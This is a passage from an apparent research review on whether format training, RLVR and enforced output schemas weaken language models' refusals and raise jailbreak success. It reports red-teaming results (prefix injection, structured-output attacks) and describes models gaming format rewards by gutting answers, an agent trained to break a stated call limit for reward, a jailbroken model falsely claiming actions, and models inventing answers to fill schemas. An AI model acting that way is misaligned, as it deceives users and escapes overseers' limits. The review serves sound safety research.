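To test this, Wang and colleagues added alarming words to harmless instructions, kept the original answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result. With four such words scattered through each instruction, the model initially refused 91% of the training requests, and after training its ASR on truly harmful requests was 69%. With the same four words together at the end, it initially refused 94%, but the ASR after training was only 5%. They think the model learned to ignore words in a predictable place, so its general tendency to refuse didn't have to change.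 With one scattered word instead of four, the model initially refused only 33%, and the ASR after training was 11%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run and a phrase-matching judge. A second experiment used a judge model and held more variables constant. The researchers rewrote the same 100 harmless instructions in four ways, each drawing more refusals than the last, and paired every version with the same answers.

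| Initial refusals of the training requests | Average harm score after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original instructions gave a score of 1.00, almost the same as the 1.01 before training. The answers and the amount of training were identical throughout, so the higher scores must come from the wording of the requests.

This account doesn't explain why training on harmless lists and poems sharply raised the ASR in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Models rarely refuse a harmless request for JSON or a list, so ordinary format training has few refusals to override and, on this account, should be fairly harmless. Overriding refusals is probably only one of the ways that harmless data cause damage.

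### Heavy and light training

The training method can matter as much as the data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and very common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which limits how much the model can change. Guo et al. and Zhang et al. both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and tested it on HEx-PHI, so their results are unusually easy to compare. The model's ASR before this training was 6.2% in one study and 7.9% in the other.

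| Alpaca examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.4% (Guo) | 2.4% (Guo) |
| 1,000 | – | 5.2% (Zhang) |
| 5,000 | 71.2% (Guo) | 44.8% (Guo) |
| 10,000 | – | 34.5% (Zhang) |

The studies used different judges and settings, but the pattern is consistent. A small amount of LoRA training did not measurably weaken refusals on this test, while a large amount weakened them a lot.

The full fine-tuning was probably harsh. Training on just 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, while with LoRA the score stayed at 68.2. In a format study, full fine-tuning on a few examples could therefore cause a large loss of safety that had little to do with format, and light LoRA training could hide a real effect.

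The training objective, which defines what training optimizes for, may matter too. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives using LoRA on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity questions, and tested the trained models with five simple jailbreaks, including prefix injection. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, attack success rates were similar across objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens on the maths data, the models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization had become the most vulnerable.

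Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate a good answer and avoid a bad one, led to the lowest ASR. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the model had an ASR of 8.7% and answered 60.0% of the maths questions correctly. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model doesn't learn it as a default, led to a similar ASR of 9.3% and 73.5% correct answers.

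The averages are weaker evidence that the objective matters. Across all lengths of training on the maths data, supervised fine-tuning had a mean ASR of 8.5%, lower than every other objective except ORPO at 6.8%. On the other three subjects, all six objectives had mean ASRs between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The claim that the objective becomes decisive in long training therefore rests mainly on the maths results. ORPO and direct preference optimization also used unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, so the training data wasn't exactly the same for all six. None of the six was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method that developers now use to train format compliance.

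### How much results vary by chance

Two training runs with the same data and method can give noticeably different results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 versions of the models and gave each one 440 unsafe requests.

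In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. Repeating the test on a single trained model also gave different results, because the models chose their words partly at random. One model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. Increasing this randomness raised the average share of requests that the Llama models answered, but made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

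Chance matters most when a study has only one run per condition. Suppose the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the averages of two conditions, with $n$ runs each, then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, the ASR averaged 13.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. If both conditions varied that much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the difference between five-run averages would have one of about 5. A rise of two or three points after format training, such as Xiao and colleagues found for Gemma on news stories and code, could easily be chance, but rises of 30 or more are much harder to dismiss that way.

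Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself does the damage, regardless of what the answers contain. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had the Llama model write its own answers, then trained it on those. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the datasets' original answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than the original model, and after more passes it was slightly less safe.

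So most of the damage seems to come from unfamiliar answers, and little from the training procedure itself. The score in *DataShield* is consistent with this, since it would be zero for an answer identical to the model's own. This suggests that training a model to use a format it already produces well should be safer than teaching it one it rarely uses.

Fine-tuning through a company's own service may have a different effect. GPT-4o-mini answered fewer unsafe requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training, which would make the effects of format hard to study in such models.

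### The control that isolates format

A rise in ASR after format training has two possible parts, a general loss that similar training would cause without the format and an addition that comes from the format. To separate them, researchers need a second copy of the model with equal training on the same content, but without the format:

$$\underbrace{\text{ASR}_{\text{format}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}_{\text{total rise}} = \underbrace{\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}_{\text{general loss}} + \underbrace{\text{ASR}_{\text{format}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}}_{\text{format-specific addition}}$$

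The test by He and colleagues, which used rewritten lists, comes closest to this design. The general loss was 13.0 points, and the list layout added another 42.5, far more than chance would explain. But the instructions hadn't asked for lists, so the additional loss measures the effect of learning to write lists unprompted rather than of following a format rule.

Xiao and colleagues' main experiments did not include a copy of the model trained on the same tasks without style requests. Testing one trained copy in several formats partly makes up for this. Llama's loss of safety appeared almost entirely in the trained format after training on news stories, but most of it also appeared in other formats after training on legal documents. They also found that refusals written in the trained style protected the model better than other refusals, which also suggests that part of the damage depends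 on format.

A control for strict formats would be simple to build. One copy of a model would be trained to answer harmless requests in JSON, and another to give the same answers in plain prose, with the same training method and number of steps. Both would be tested on the same harmful requests, with and without a demand for JSON, over several seeds. If the two copies became equally easy to jailbreak, the format would not be at fault. If the JSON copy became easier to jailbreak than the other, the reason might be that its training answers were less familiar to the model. A third copy, trained on JSON answers the model wrote itself, would help to test that.

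## Does reinforcement learning on checkable rules weaken refusals?

Developers now often train strict format compliance using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but most of the evidence that training weakens refusals comes from supervised fine-tuning. RLVR could easily have a different effect. In supervised fine-tuning, most of the damage seems to come from training on answers that are unfamiliar to the model, whereas RLVR only makes the model's own answers more or less likely. RLVR might leave refusals intact, or it might gradually make the model less likely to refuse.

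### What a format reward measures

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual reward as the share of constraints that a response meets. Suppose a user asks how to forge a prescription and wants the answer in exactly three bullet points. A refusal in an ordinary sentence scores 0, while a refusal or a harmful answer in three bullet points scores 1.

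Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RLVR algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If lists earn a reward of 1 and prose earns 0, a group of five prose refusals, two refusals in bullets and one harmful list has an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Each prose refusal then gets −0.77 and each list gets +1.29, so GRPO encourages the harmful list as much as each refusal in bullets.

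Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive where this kind of training would end up if it ran all the way to its optimum. If $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the original probability of a type of response $r$, and $g(r)$ is its expected reward, the final probability is

$$p^{*}(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. Experiments often set $\beta$ at 0.05 or lower. At 0.05, the probability of a response with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Prose refusals would practically disappear, while bulleted refusals and harmful lists would keep their original ratio. The table applies this to two invented models.

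| Response | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a sentence | 90% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Refusal in three bullets | 8% | 80% | 1% | 33% |
| Harmful answer in three bullets | 2% | 20% | 2% | 67% |

Both models initially give a harmful answer 2% of the time. After training, Model B gives one much more often because it rarely refused in bullets before training. In the formula from the competition case, this training raises $f$, the probability of obeying the format rule, to 1 and leaves $r_1$, the probability of refusing while obeying it, unchanged. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the shift should be smaller in practice.

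The shift also requires harmful requests in the training data. If every training prompt is harmless, no refusal of a harmful request loses reward, and refusals can weaken only as a side effect of training on the harmless prompts. The shift also depends on the type of rule. A one-sentence refusal gets full reward under a 100-word limit, but it would lose reward under a rule that requires a minimum length or a particular keyword.

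It is unclear how often harmful requests get into this kind of training. Yoon and colleagues used a set of 95,373 prompts, each made by adding one to five constraints to an instruction from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. If any of those instructions were harmful, training would have rewarded the model for following the format but not for refusing. The set is public, so checking it for harmful instructions would be fairly easy.

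RLVR can stop models from refusing harmful requests when the reward favours compliance. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models jailbroken with RLVR that complied strongly with harmful requests and claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing. But this was an attack on the models' safety training, so it doesn't show what an ordinary format reward would do.

### Evidence from maths and code

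Cho and colleagues used their formula to ask when RLVR leaves safety unchanged. Let $s(r)$ be the probability that a response of type $r$ is safe, and let $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. They show that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s]\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\big|\text{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

The left side is the change in safety. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the right side is zero and training can't make the model less safe. The proof also assumes that each type of response has a fixed probability of succeeding and a fixed probability of being safe.

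Independence is plausible for a maths reward because a request for a forged prescription has no correct numerical answer, so refusing and complying both score 0. The assumption does not hold for the request for three bullets, since prose refusals are always safe and always score 0. For models A and B, the right side comes to 18 and about 65 percentage points, matching the safety each lost in the table.

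Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the drop in safety for cases without independence, based on how far the model has moved from its starting point. For model A this limit is 300 percentage points, which is uninformative because safety can't fall by more than 100. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but in a real model, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, which is how harmless fine-tuning can damage refusals.

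Their experiments compared six Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR and two trained with supervised fine-tuning against the models they started from. All the training tasks were maths or code, and none involved a rule about format, length or keywords. The tests used 1,418 harmful or controversial prompts from five sets. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

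The average hides a difference between the models. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest set, which had 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
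| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Only the maths model answered fewer harmful requests after training, and it had answered most of them before. The rate rose at least slightly for every other model. Most of these increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is nearly four times its standard error. On the other four sets, that model's rate changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction.

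RLVR did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but Cho and colleagues' conclusion that it preserves safety is a bit too strong for the models that were safest to begin with. The training method may not explain the whole gap, since other teams had trained the two supervised models on different data. The tests also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, so they provide little evidence about resistance to attacks.

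### Evidence from format rules

The closest thing to a direct test comes from a study of forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on 13,000 prompts with IFEval-style constraints. They used both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, with answers from a larger Llama model for the supervised version. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on five other tasks:

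$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \big(A_j^{\text{before}} - A_j^{\text{after}}\big)$$

Two of the five tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measured safety. The other three covered general knowledge and mathematics. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Gain on format rules | Average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 |
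| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 |

Chen and colleagues report the average drop across five tasks but not separate safety scores. Llama's average drop of 3.4 points is 17 points in total. If that loss were split equally between the two safety tests, Llama would have lost 8.5 points on each, or more if its other scores had risen. Qwen's total drop is only 1 point, so its safety scores could have fallen much only if it had improved a lot on something else.

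When Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train the same Llama model on general knowledge or arithmetic, its average on the other tasks rose slightly. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made a clear difference only when Llama models were trained on format rules. Format training may therefore disturb Llama more than other RLVR does, though nothing shows that it affects refusals.

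Chen and colleagues attribute RLVR's advantage to training on the model's current answers. Supervised training on answers the model wrote before training still caused some forgetting. After format training, the average drop was 6.9 points for the smallest Llama model and 3.0 for the smallest Qwen model, compared with 1.6 and 0.6 with GRPO. Most of the forgetting went away when two Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers does far less damage than training on a dataset's.

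But in a simple simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. A strict format that a model almost never produces might therefore be riskier than a familiar one, even with RLVR.

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained a model with a reward designed specifically for JSON. They gave Qwen3-4B 250 steps of GRPO on requests for recipes, with five rewards added together:

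| Component | Most it can add to the total |
|---|---|
| The output is valid JSON | 1.0 |
| All the required fields are present | 1.0 |
| The content matches a reference answer | 0.5 |
| The output uses the usual markings for a JSON block | 0.4 |
| The length is within limits | 0 (a small penalty if not) |

The model produced the right structure 89.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The paper is about whether other software can reliably read the output. All the training requests were for recipes, and Hu and Wu measured structure, content and speed, not resistance to jailbreaks.

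Under this reward, a refusal that fills in every required field could score 2.4 out of a possible 2.9, while a refusal in plain prose would score about 0. The formatted refusal would lose points only for not matching the reference answer. If the reference answers to harmful requests were refusals in JSON, the same reward would train the model to refuse within the format.

Reports on large training runs don't show whether rewarding a model for following format rules weakens its refusals. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes reinforcement learning that also rewards maths, code and general quality, so a change in refusals could come from any of these rewards.

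No published study appears to have measured attack success rate (ASR) before and after RLVR on format, length or keyword rules alone. Chen and colleagues could give a first answer by publishing their two safety scores separately. A fuller experiment would train two copies of a model on format rules, one with only harmless requests and the other with some harmful requests mixed in. It would then count harmful answers, prose refusals and formatted refusals separately. It should also keep the models' reasoning similar in length, because *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that RLVR lengthens reasoning, which can create openings for jailbreaks.

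### What a model gives up for reward

Without a direct test, the best clues come from studies of what gets worse in a model when the reward doesn't measure it. Yoon and colleagues found that format rewards can make the content of responses much worse. Across five versions of small models, RLVR on constraints raised the share of IFBench prompts on which a model met every constraint from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

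Large models can do this too. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when it received a request by itself. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied with little more than five numbers, and the checker gave it full marks.

A model that drops the substance of an answer to pass a checker might also drop a refusal, but its harmful answers might be useless too. A rise in attack success rate after this kind of training could therefore partly reflect nearly empty answers that a phrase-matching judge counts as successes.

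As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues add a small bonus for responses that the original model would have been reasonably likely to give without the format rule. With the bonus, quality stayed at 4.59 on average while constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6%. The bonus might also protect refusals, since refusing is a safety-trained model's most likely response to a harmful request.

Shallow safety alignment could keep the bonus from protecting refusals, however. The bonus depends on the average log-probability of all the tokens in a response. If only the first token of a 200-token harmful answer is unlikely, with a probability of 0.01, that token lowers the average by just 0.023. The harmful answer could then earn nearly the same bonus as a refusal. The reported results cover quality and instruction following, so it is still unknown whether the bonus protects refusals.

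Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied a conflict between reward and rules more directly, though the experiments concern permissions in agent tasks, not jailbreaks. In one task, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to complete jobs using local computation and calls to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of calls, but nothing enforced the limit, and exceeding it let the model do more work and earn more reward. The model could always finish the basic task within the limit.

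| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task within a strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Trained on the task reward alone, the model learned to ignore a limit stated in its instructions. It met the basic goal in all 48 attempts before and after training, so the fall from 72.9% to 25.0% came entirely from breaking the limit. Judged only by the amount of work done, the training would have looked successful.

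Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ of 1 whenever the model broke a rule:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{rule broken}]$$

In theory, the penalty makes obeying the best strategy whenever $\lambda$ exceeds the extra reward available from breaking the rule. After training with the penalty, the model obeyed more often than before training and did slightly more work. When Shen added the penalty only after the model had learned to break the rules, it only partly undid the damage.

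Including conflicts in fewer training tasks reduced violations only at first. With conflicts in 25% of tasks, the model broke the limit for profit in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% when every task contained one. After more training on the 25% mixture, the rate rose to 97.9%. If refusals behave similarly, a modest number of harmful requests in a format dataset could weaken them, given enough training.

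Format rewards should be less dangerous than this, though. Shen built the tasks so that breaking the rule always earned a higher reward than obeying it. In the example with three bullets, a refusal in the right format earns the same reward as the harmful answer, so any penalty for harm would make the refusal score higher. But the penalty is hard to apply because a program can't easily recognise harm.

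### Rewarding refusals as well as format

Developers can avoid some of that difficulty by labelling the prompts as harmful or harmless in advance. The program then only has to detect whether the model refused. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, a different team from those behind *Any-Depth Alignment* and *DataShield*, trained models this way. The models had to write their reasoning about safety between one pair of markers and then their answer between another. The safety reward was

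$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if the request is harmless} \end{cases}$$

$V_f$ is 1 if the response follows the format, $V_r$ is 1 if it refuses, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are the weights of the two checks. If both weights are 1, a correctly formatted refusal of a harmful request earns 2 and a correctly formatted harmful answer earns 1. On a harmless request, a correctly formatted answer earns 1 and a correctly formatted refusal earns 0. A separate reward for helpfulness applies only to harmless requests.

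Fewer than 200 training steps produced large improvements. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on WildGuardTest and on PAIR, an adaptive jailbreak method, and the models' accuracy on harmless requests that they should not refuse.

| Model | WildGuardTest | PAIR | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
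| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

These models learned a strict format and became harder to jailbreak, so training on format doesn't have to weaken refusals. The format probably helped, because it required every response to begin by assessing whether the request was safe. Some of the attacks used prefix injection, and in one example the trained model assessed the request and refused instead of writing the agreeable opening the attack asked for. The shallow alignment account would predict this if the first tokens of a response start a safety check.

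The Llama model's score on school maths problems fell by 8.3 points, although both Qwen models improved. The 7-billion-parameter model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a related reward that a response earns only if it is safe and doesn't refuse without good reason.

Developers would need to improve AlphaAlign's check for refusals before combining it with ordinary format rules. The check looks for stock phrases, and the training template gives the model one to use. A refusal spread over three bullets or several JSON fields might contain none of those phrases, and the check would then count it as compliance and withhold the reward. AlphaAlign's developers also chose the format themselves and included a place for refusing. Zhang and colleagues did not separately test what happens when a user demands a different format.

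## What happens when the required format leaves no room for a refusal

If a user's format has no place for a refusal and the decoder enforces that format, the model can't refuse, however well its developers trained it. Suppose a landlord's software asks a model to rate a prospective tenant's honesty from a surname alone. The schema has one field, which accepts only "low", "medium" or "high". The table gives invented probabilities for two versions of a model.

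| Response | Original model, no schema | After more refusal training, no schema | Either version, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a sentence | 90% | 99.9% | 0% |
| "low" | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| "medium" | 8% | 0.08% | 80% |
| "high" | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |

The extra training made the model a hundred times less likely to rate the tenant, but under the schema both versions give a rating every time. If $L$ is the set of outputs that the schema permits and $p(y)$ is the model's own probability of writing output $y$, enforcement in this simple case turns the probability of each permitted output into

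$$p(y \mid L) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y')}$$

Only the ratios between permitted outputs affect the result, and refusal training that lowers all three ratings equally leaves those ratios alone.

Training matters again when the schema permits an output that counts as a refusal. Suppose the schema also accepts "cannot assess". Without the schema, the better-trained model writes a prose refusal 99.85% of the time, "cannot assess" 0.05% of the time and a rating 0.10% of the time. The schema blocks the prose refusals, so the model would answer "cannot assess" in a third of cases and rate the tenant in the other two-thirds. A model that almost always refuses in prose can still often fail to refuse under a schema if it was rarely trained to refuse inside a format.

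In the formula from the competition case, enforcement sets $f$, the probability of obeying the format rule, to 1 for every model, so format training can't raise it further. Training could still make a model easier to jailbreak by lowering $r_1$, the probability of refusing while obeying the rule, for example if the training data include thousands of completed forms but no refusals.

### One unanswerable question in several formats

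In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026), an independent researcher, measured what models do when a form leaves no way to answer honestly. The paper covers invented facts, not help with harmful requests.

The main test used 40 made-up social media posts. Each included engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description was therefore invented, and a program could score the JSON responses without a judge.

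Usman kept the posts and the question the same and changed only the answer format. In one condition, the model wrote two to four sentences of prose. In another, it filled in a JSON schema whose fields all accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In a third, a stricter schema removed those options and required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The table shows how often the models invented an answer. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each JSON condition.

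| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape | JSON without an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 1 of 40 trials when it replied in prose, in none when the schema left room for a refusal, and in all 40 when it didn't. For instance, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 13% for prose and 91% to 100% for the schema with no room for a refusal, so chance can't explain the difference.

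In this part of the study, the prompt requested the schema but nothing enforced it. GPT-5.5 filled in the form every time, although it could have objected in a sentence, as Haiku did in all 40 trials and Opus did in 39 of 53. No honest response fitted the schema, so the rate of invention measured how often a model obeyed the format.

Usman concludes that training, not size, determines whether a model resists, because Haiku resisted more than Sonnet despite belonging to Anthropic's smallest line of models. That is plausible, but the comparison can't identify what made Haiku resist, because the three Claude models also come from different releases and nobody outside Anthropic knows how their training differed.

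### How much did the format cause?

Usman argues that the form itself causes models to invent answers, but most of the evidence for this comes from GPT-5.5. Eight of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a stricter format could hardly raise the rate. Sonnet did slightly better in JSON than in prose. Haiku invented reactions in 55% of its prose answers but in none under the strictest schema, perhaps because an impossible form made the missing evidence more obvious.

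The prose figures are also less certain than the others, because a language model judged the prose answers. It agreed with a second judge on 93% of answers, and scored 0.61 for agreement beyond chance. Errors of that size couldn't produce GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, but they could produce some of the smaller differences.

An escape option helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.5 used it every time and Opus 91% of the time, compared with 42% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. Of the nine open models, Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials and the other eight rarely or never did, so Usman overstates the result in writing that all nine ignored it.

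Usman then ran five of the open models under constrained decoding, with 40 trials for each model and schema. The models invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape and in 100% of trials with one. They used the escape 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. A typical response that used it gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction, then reported insufficient evidence of controversy.

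Usman interprets this as models avoiding the escape wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. The pattern only weakly supports this, since all 12 uses came from two models, nine of them from Qwen2.5 7B. It does show that a decoder can permit an escape that a model almost never takes, as with the invented model that rarely wrote "cannot assess".

The experiment gives little evidence about how enforcement affects a model that would otherwise decline. These five models had invented answers in 82% to 100% of their prose responses, so the decoder had few honest answers to block. Enforcing the same schema on Haiku or Opus would be a much better test, because both often broke the format to object.

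### Some fields leave more room than others

In a second test, Usman used 20 customer support tickets that listed details such as priority and earlier contacts but had no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the format included an escape option. When the format had no such option, it invented information in all 20 trials.

GPT-5.5 made up the content of some fields but not others. It chose a sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. Where a field accepted free text, it usually declined to invent an answer. It invented complaints in 3 trials and never invented a quote, writing instead that none was available. One invented field was enough for the whole response to count as an invention, so the 100% rate overstates how much GPT-5.5 made up.

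The Claude models invented nothing on the tickets in any format. Without an escape, Haiku and Sonnet objected in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON, which a program could at least read, but it replaced the expected fields with a status reporting insufficient data and a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply refusing to fill in forms.

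Enforcement would have blocked both the prose objections and Opus's improvised JSON. These models were honest only because they could break the format.

Telling a model not to guess was also unreliable. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut the rate of invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%. With the schema that had no escape option, the same instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three open models. Another open model, Phi-4, went from inventing answers in 100% of trials to 0% by leaving every field empty, which an enforced schema would presumably have prevented. These comparisons used only ten trials per model.

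### From invented answers to harmful ones

None of the requests in *PhantomFill* was harmful, so its results don't measure attack success. GPT-5.5 never broke a format to admit that evidence was missing. It might still break one to refuse a request for help with a weapon, because developers probably put more effort into training models to refuse such requests than to admit ignorance.

Whether a model invents an answer can depend heavily on the subject. Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials and a customer's words in none, although both schemas required information it didn't have. Usman suggests that models learn from safety training that fabricating a person's words is harmful but summarising a crowd is not. If so, models should break the format more readily for harmful requests. However, the ticket schema required an exact quote, which may have made the missing information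 easier to detect.

Epifantsev and colleagues' test of single-letter answers is closer to a test of refusals, because the questions were about hazardous subjects. As with GPT-5.5, requesting a format in the prompt was enough to displace the response the model would otherwise have given. But the models were small, so they are a poor guide to how current leading models would behave.

A fixed list of values also limits how much practical help a model can give. Useful instructions usually take more than a one-word label, and a field long enough to hold them can also hold a refusal. Even so, a study of structured-output attacks presented at CCS 2026, a computer security conference, found that attackers who controlled the schema had very high success rates against several leading models of 2025. However, attacks through an enforced schema provide little evidence about the effect of format training.

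### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

Comparing free prose with an enforced format mixes two changes, because the prompt usually asks for the format as well. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated them by measuring accuracy $A$ in three conditions:

$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{asked}})}_{\text{cost of asking}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{asked}} - A_{\text{enforced}})}_{\text{cost of enforcing}}$$

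They tested ten models on maths, science, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the first three tasks, asking for a format lowered the six open models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format.

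The averages for individual models vary a lot. The table shows a selection, in percentage points relative to free prose.

| Model | Asked | Asked and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

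The three newest commercial models lost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format, so asking for a format need not reduce accuracy. When the decoder enforced the format, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on maths still fell by 59.4 points in XML but rose by 2.2 in JSON, so the damage from enforcement can evidently depend on the format.

The split between 3.9 and 1.6 points probably doesn't apply to refusals. The correct answer to a maths problem fits in a JSON field, but a prose refusal doesn't fit in a fixed list of allowed answers. Enforcement could therefore eliminate all of a model's refusals but very few of its correct answers. A jailbreak study could still use the same three conditions, sending identical harmful requests with no format, a requested format and an enforced format. Only the drop in refusals between the first two conditions could result from the model following the format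 instruction.

Lee and colleagues also describe a known flaw in ordinary constrained decoding, which checks whether the next token is valid but not whether the model would go on to complete a valid output. A newer approach, grammar-aligned decoding, is meant to sample complete outputs in proportion to the model's own probability of writing them, as in the formula for the landlord's form.

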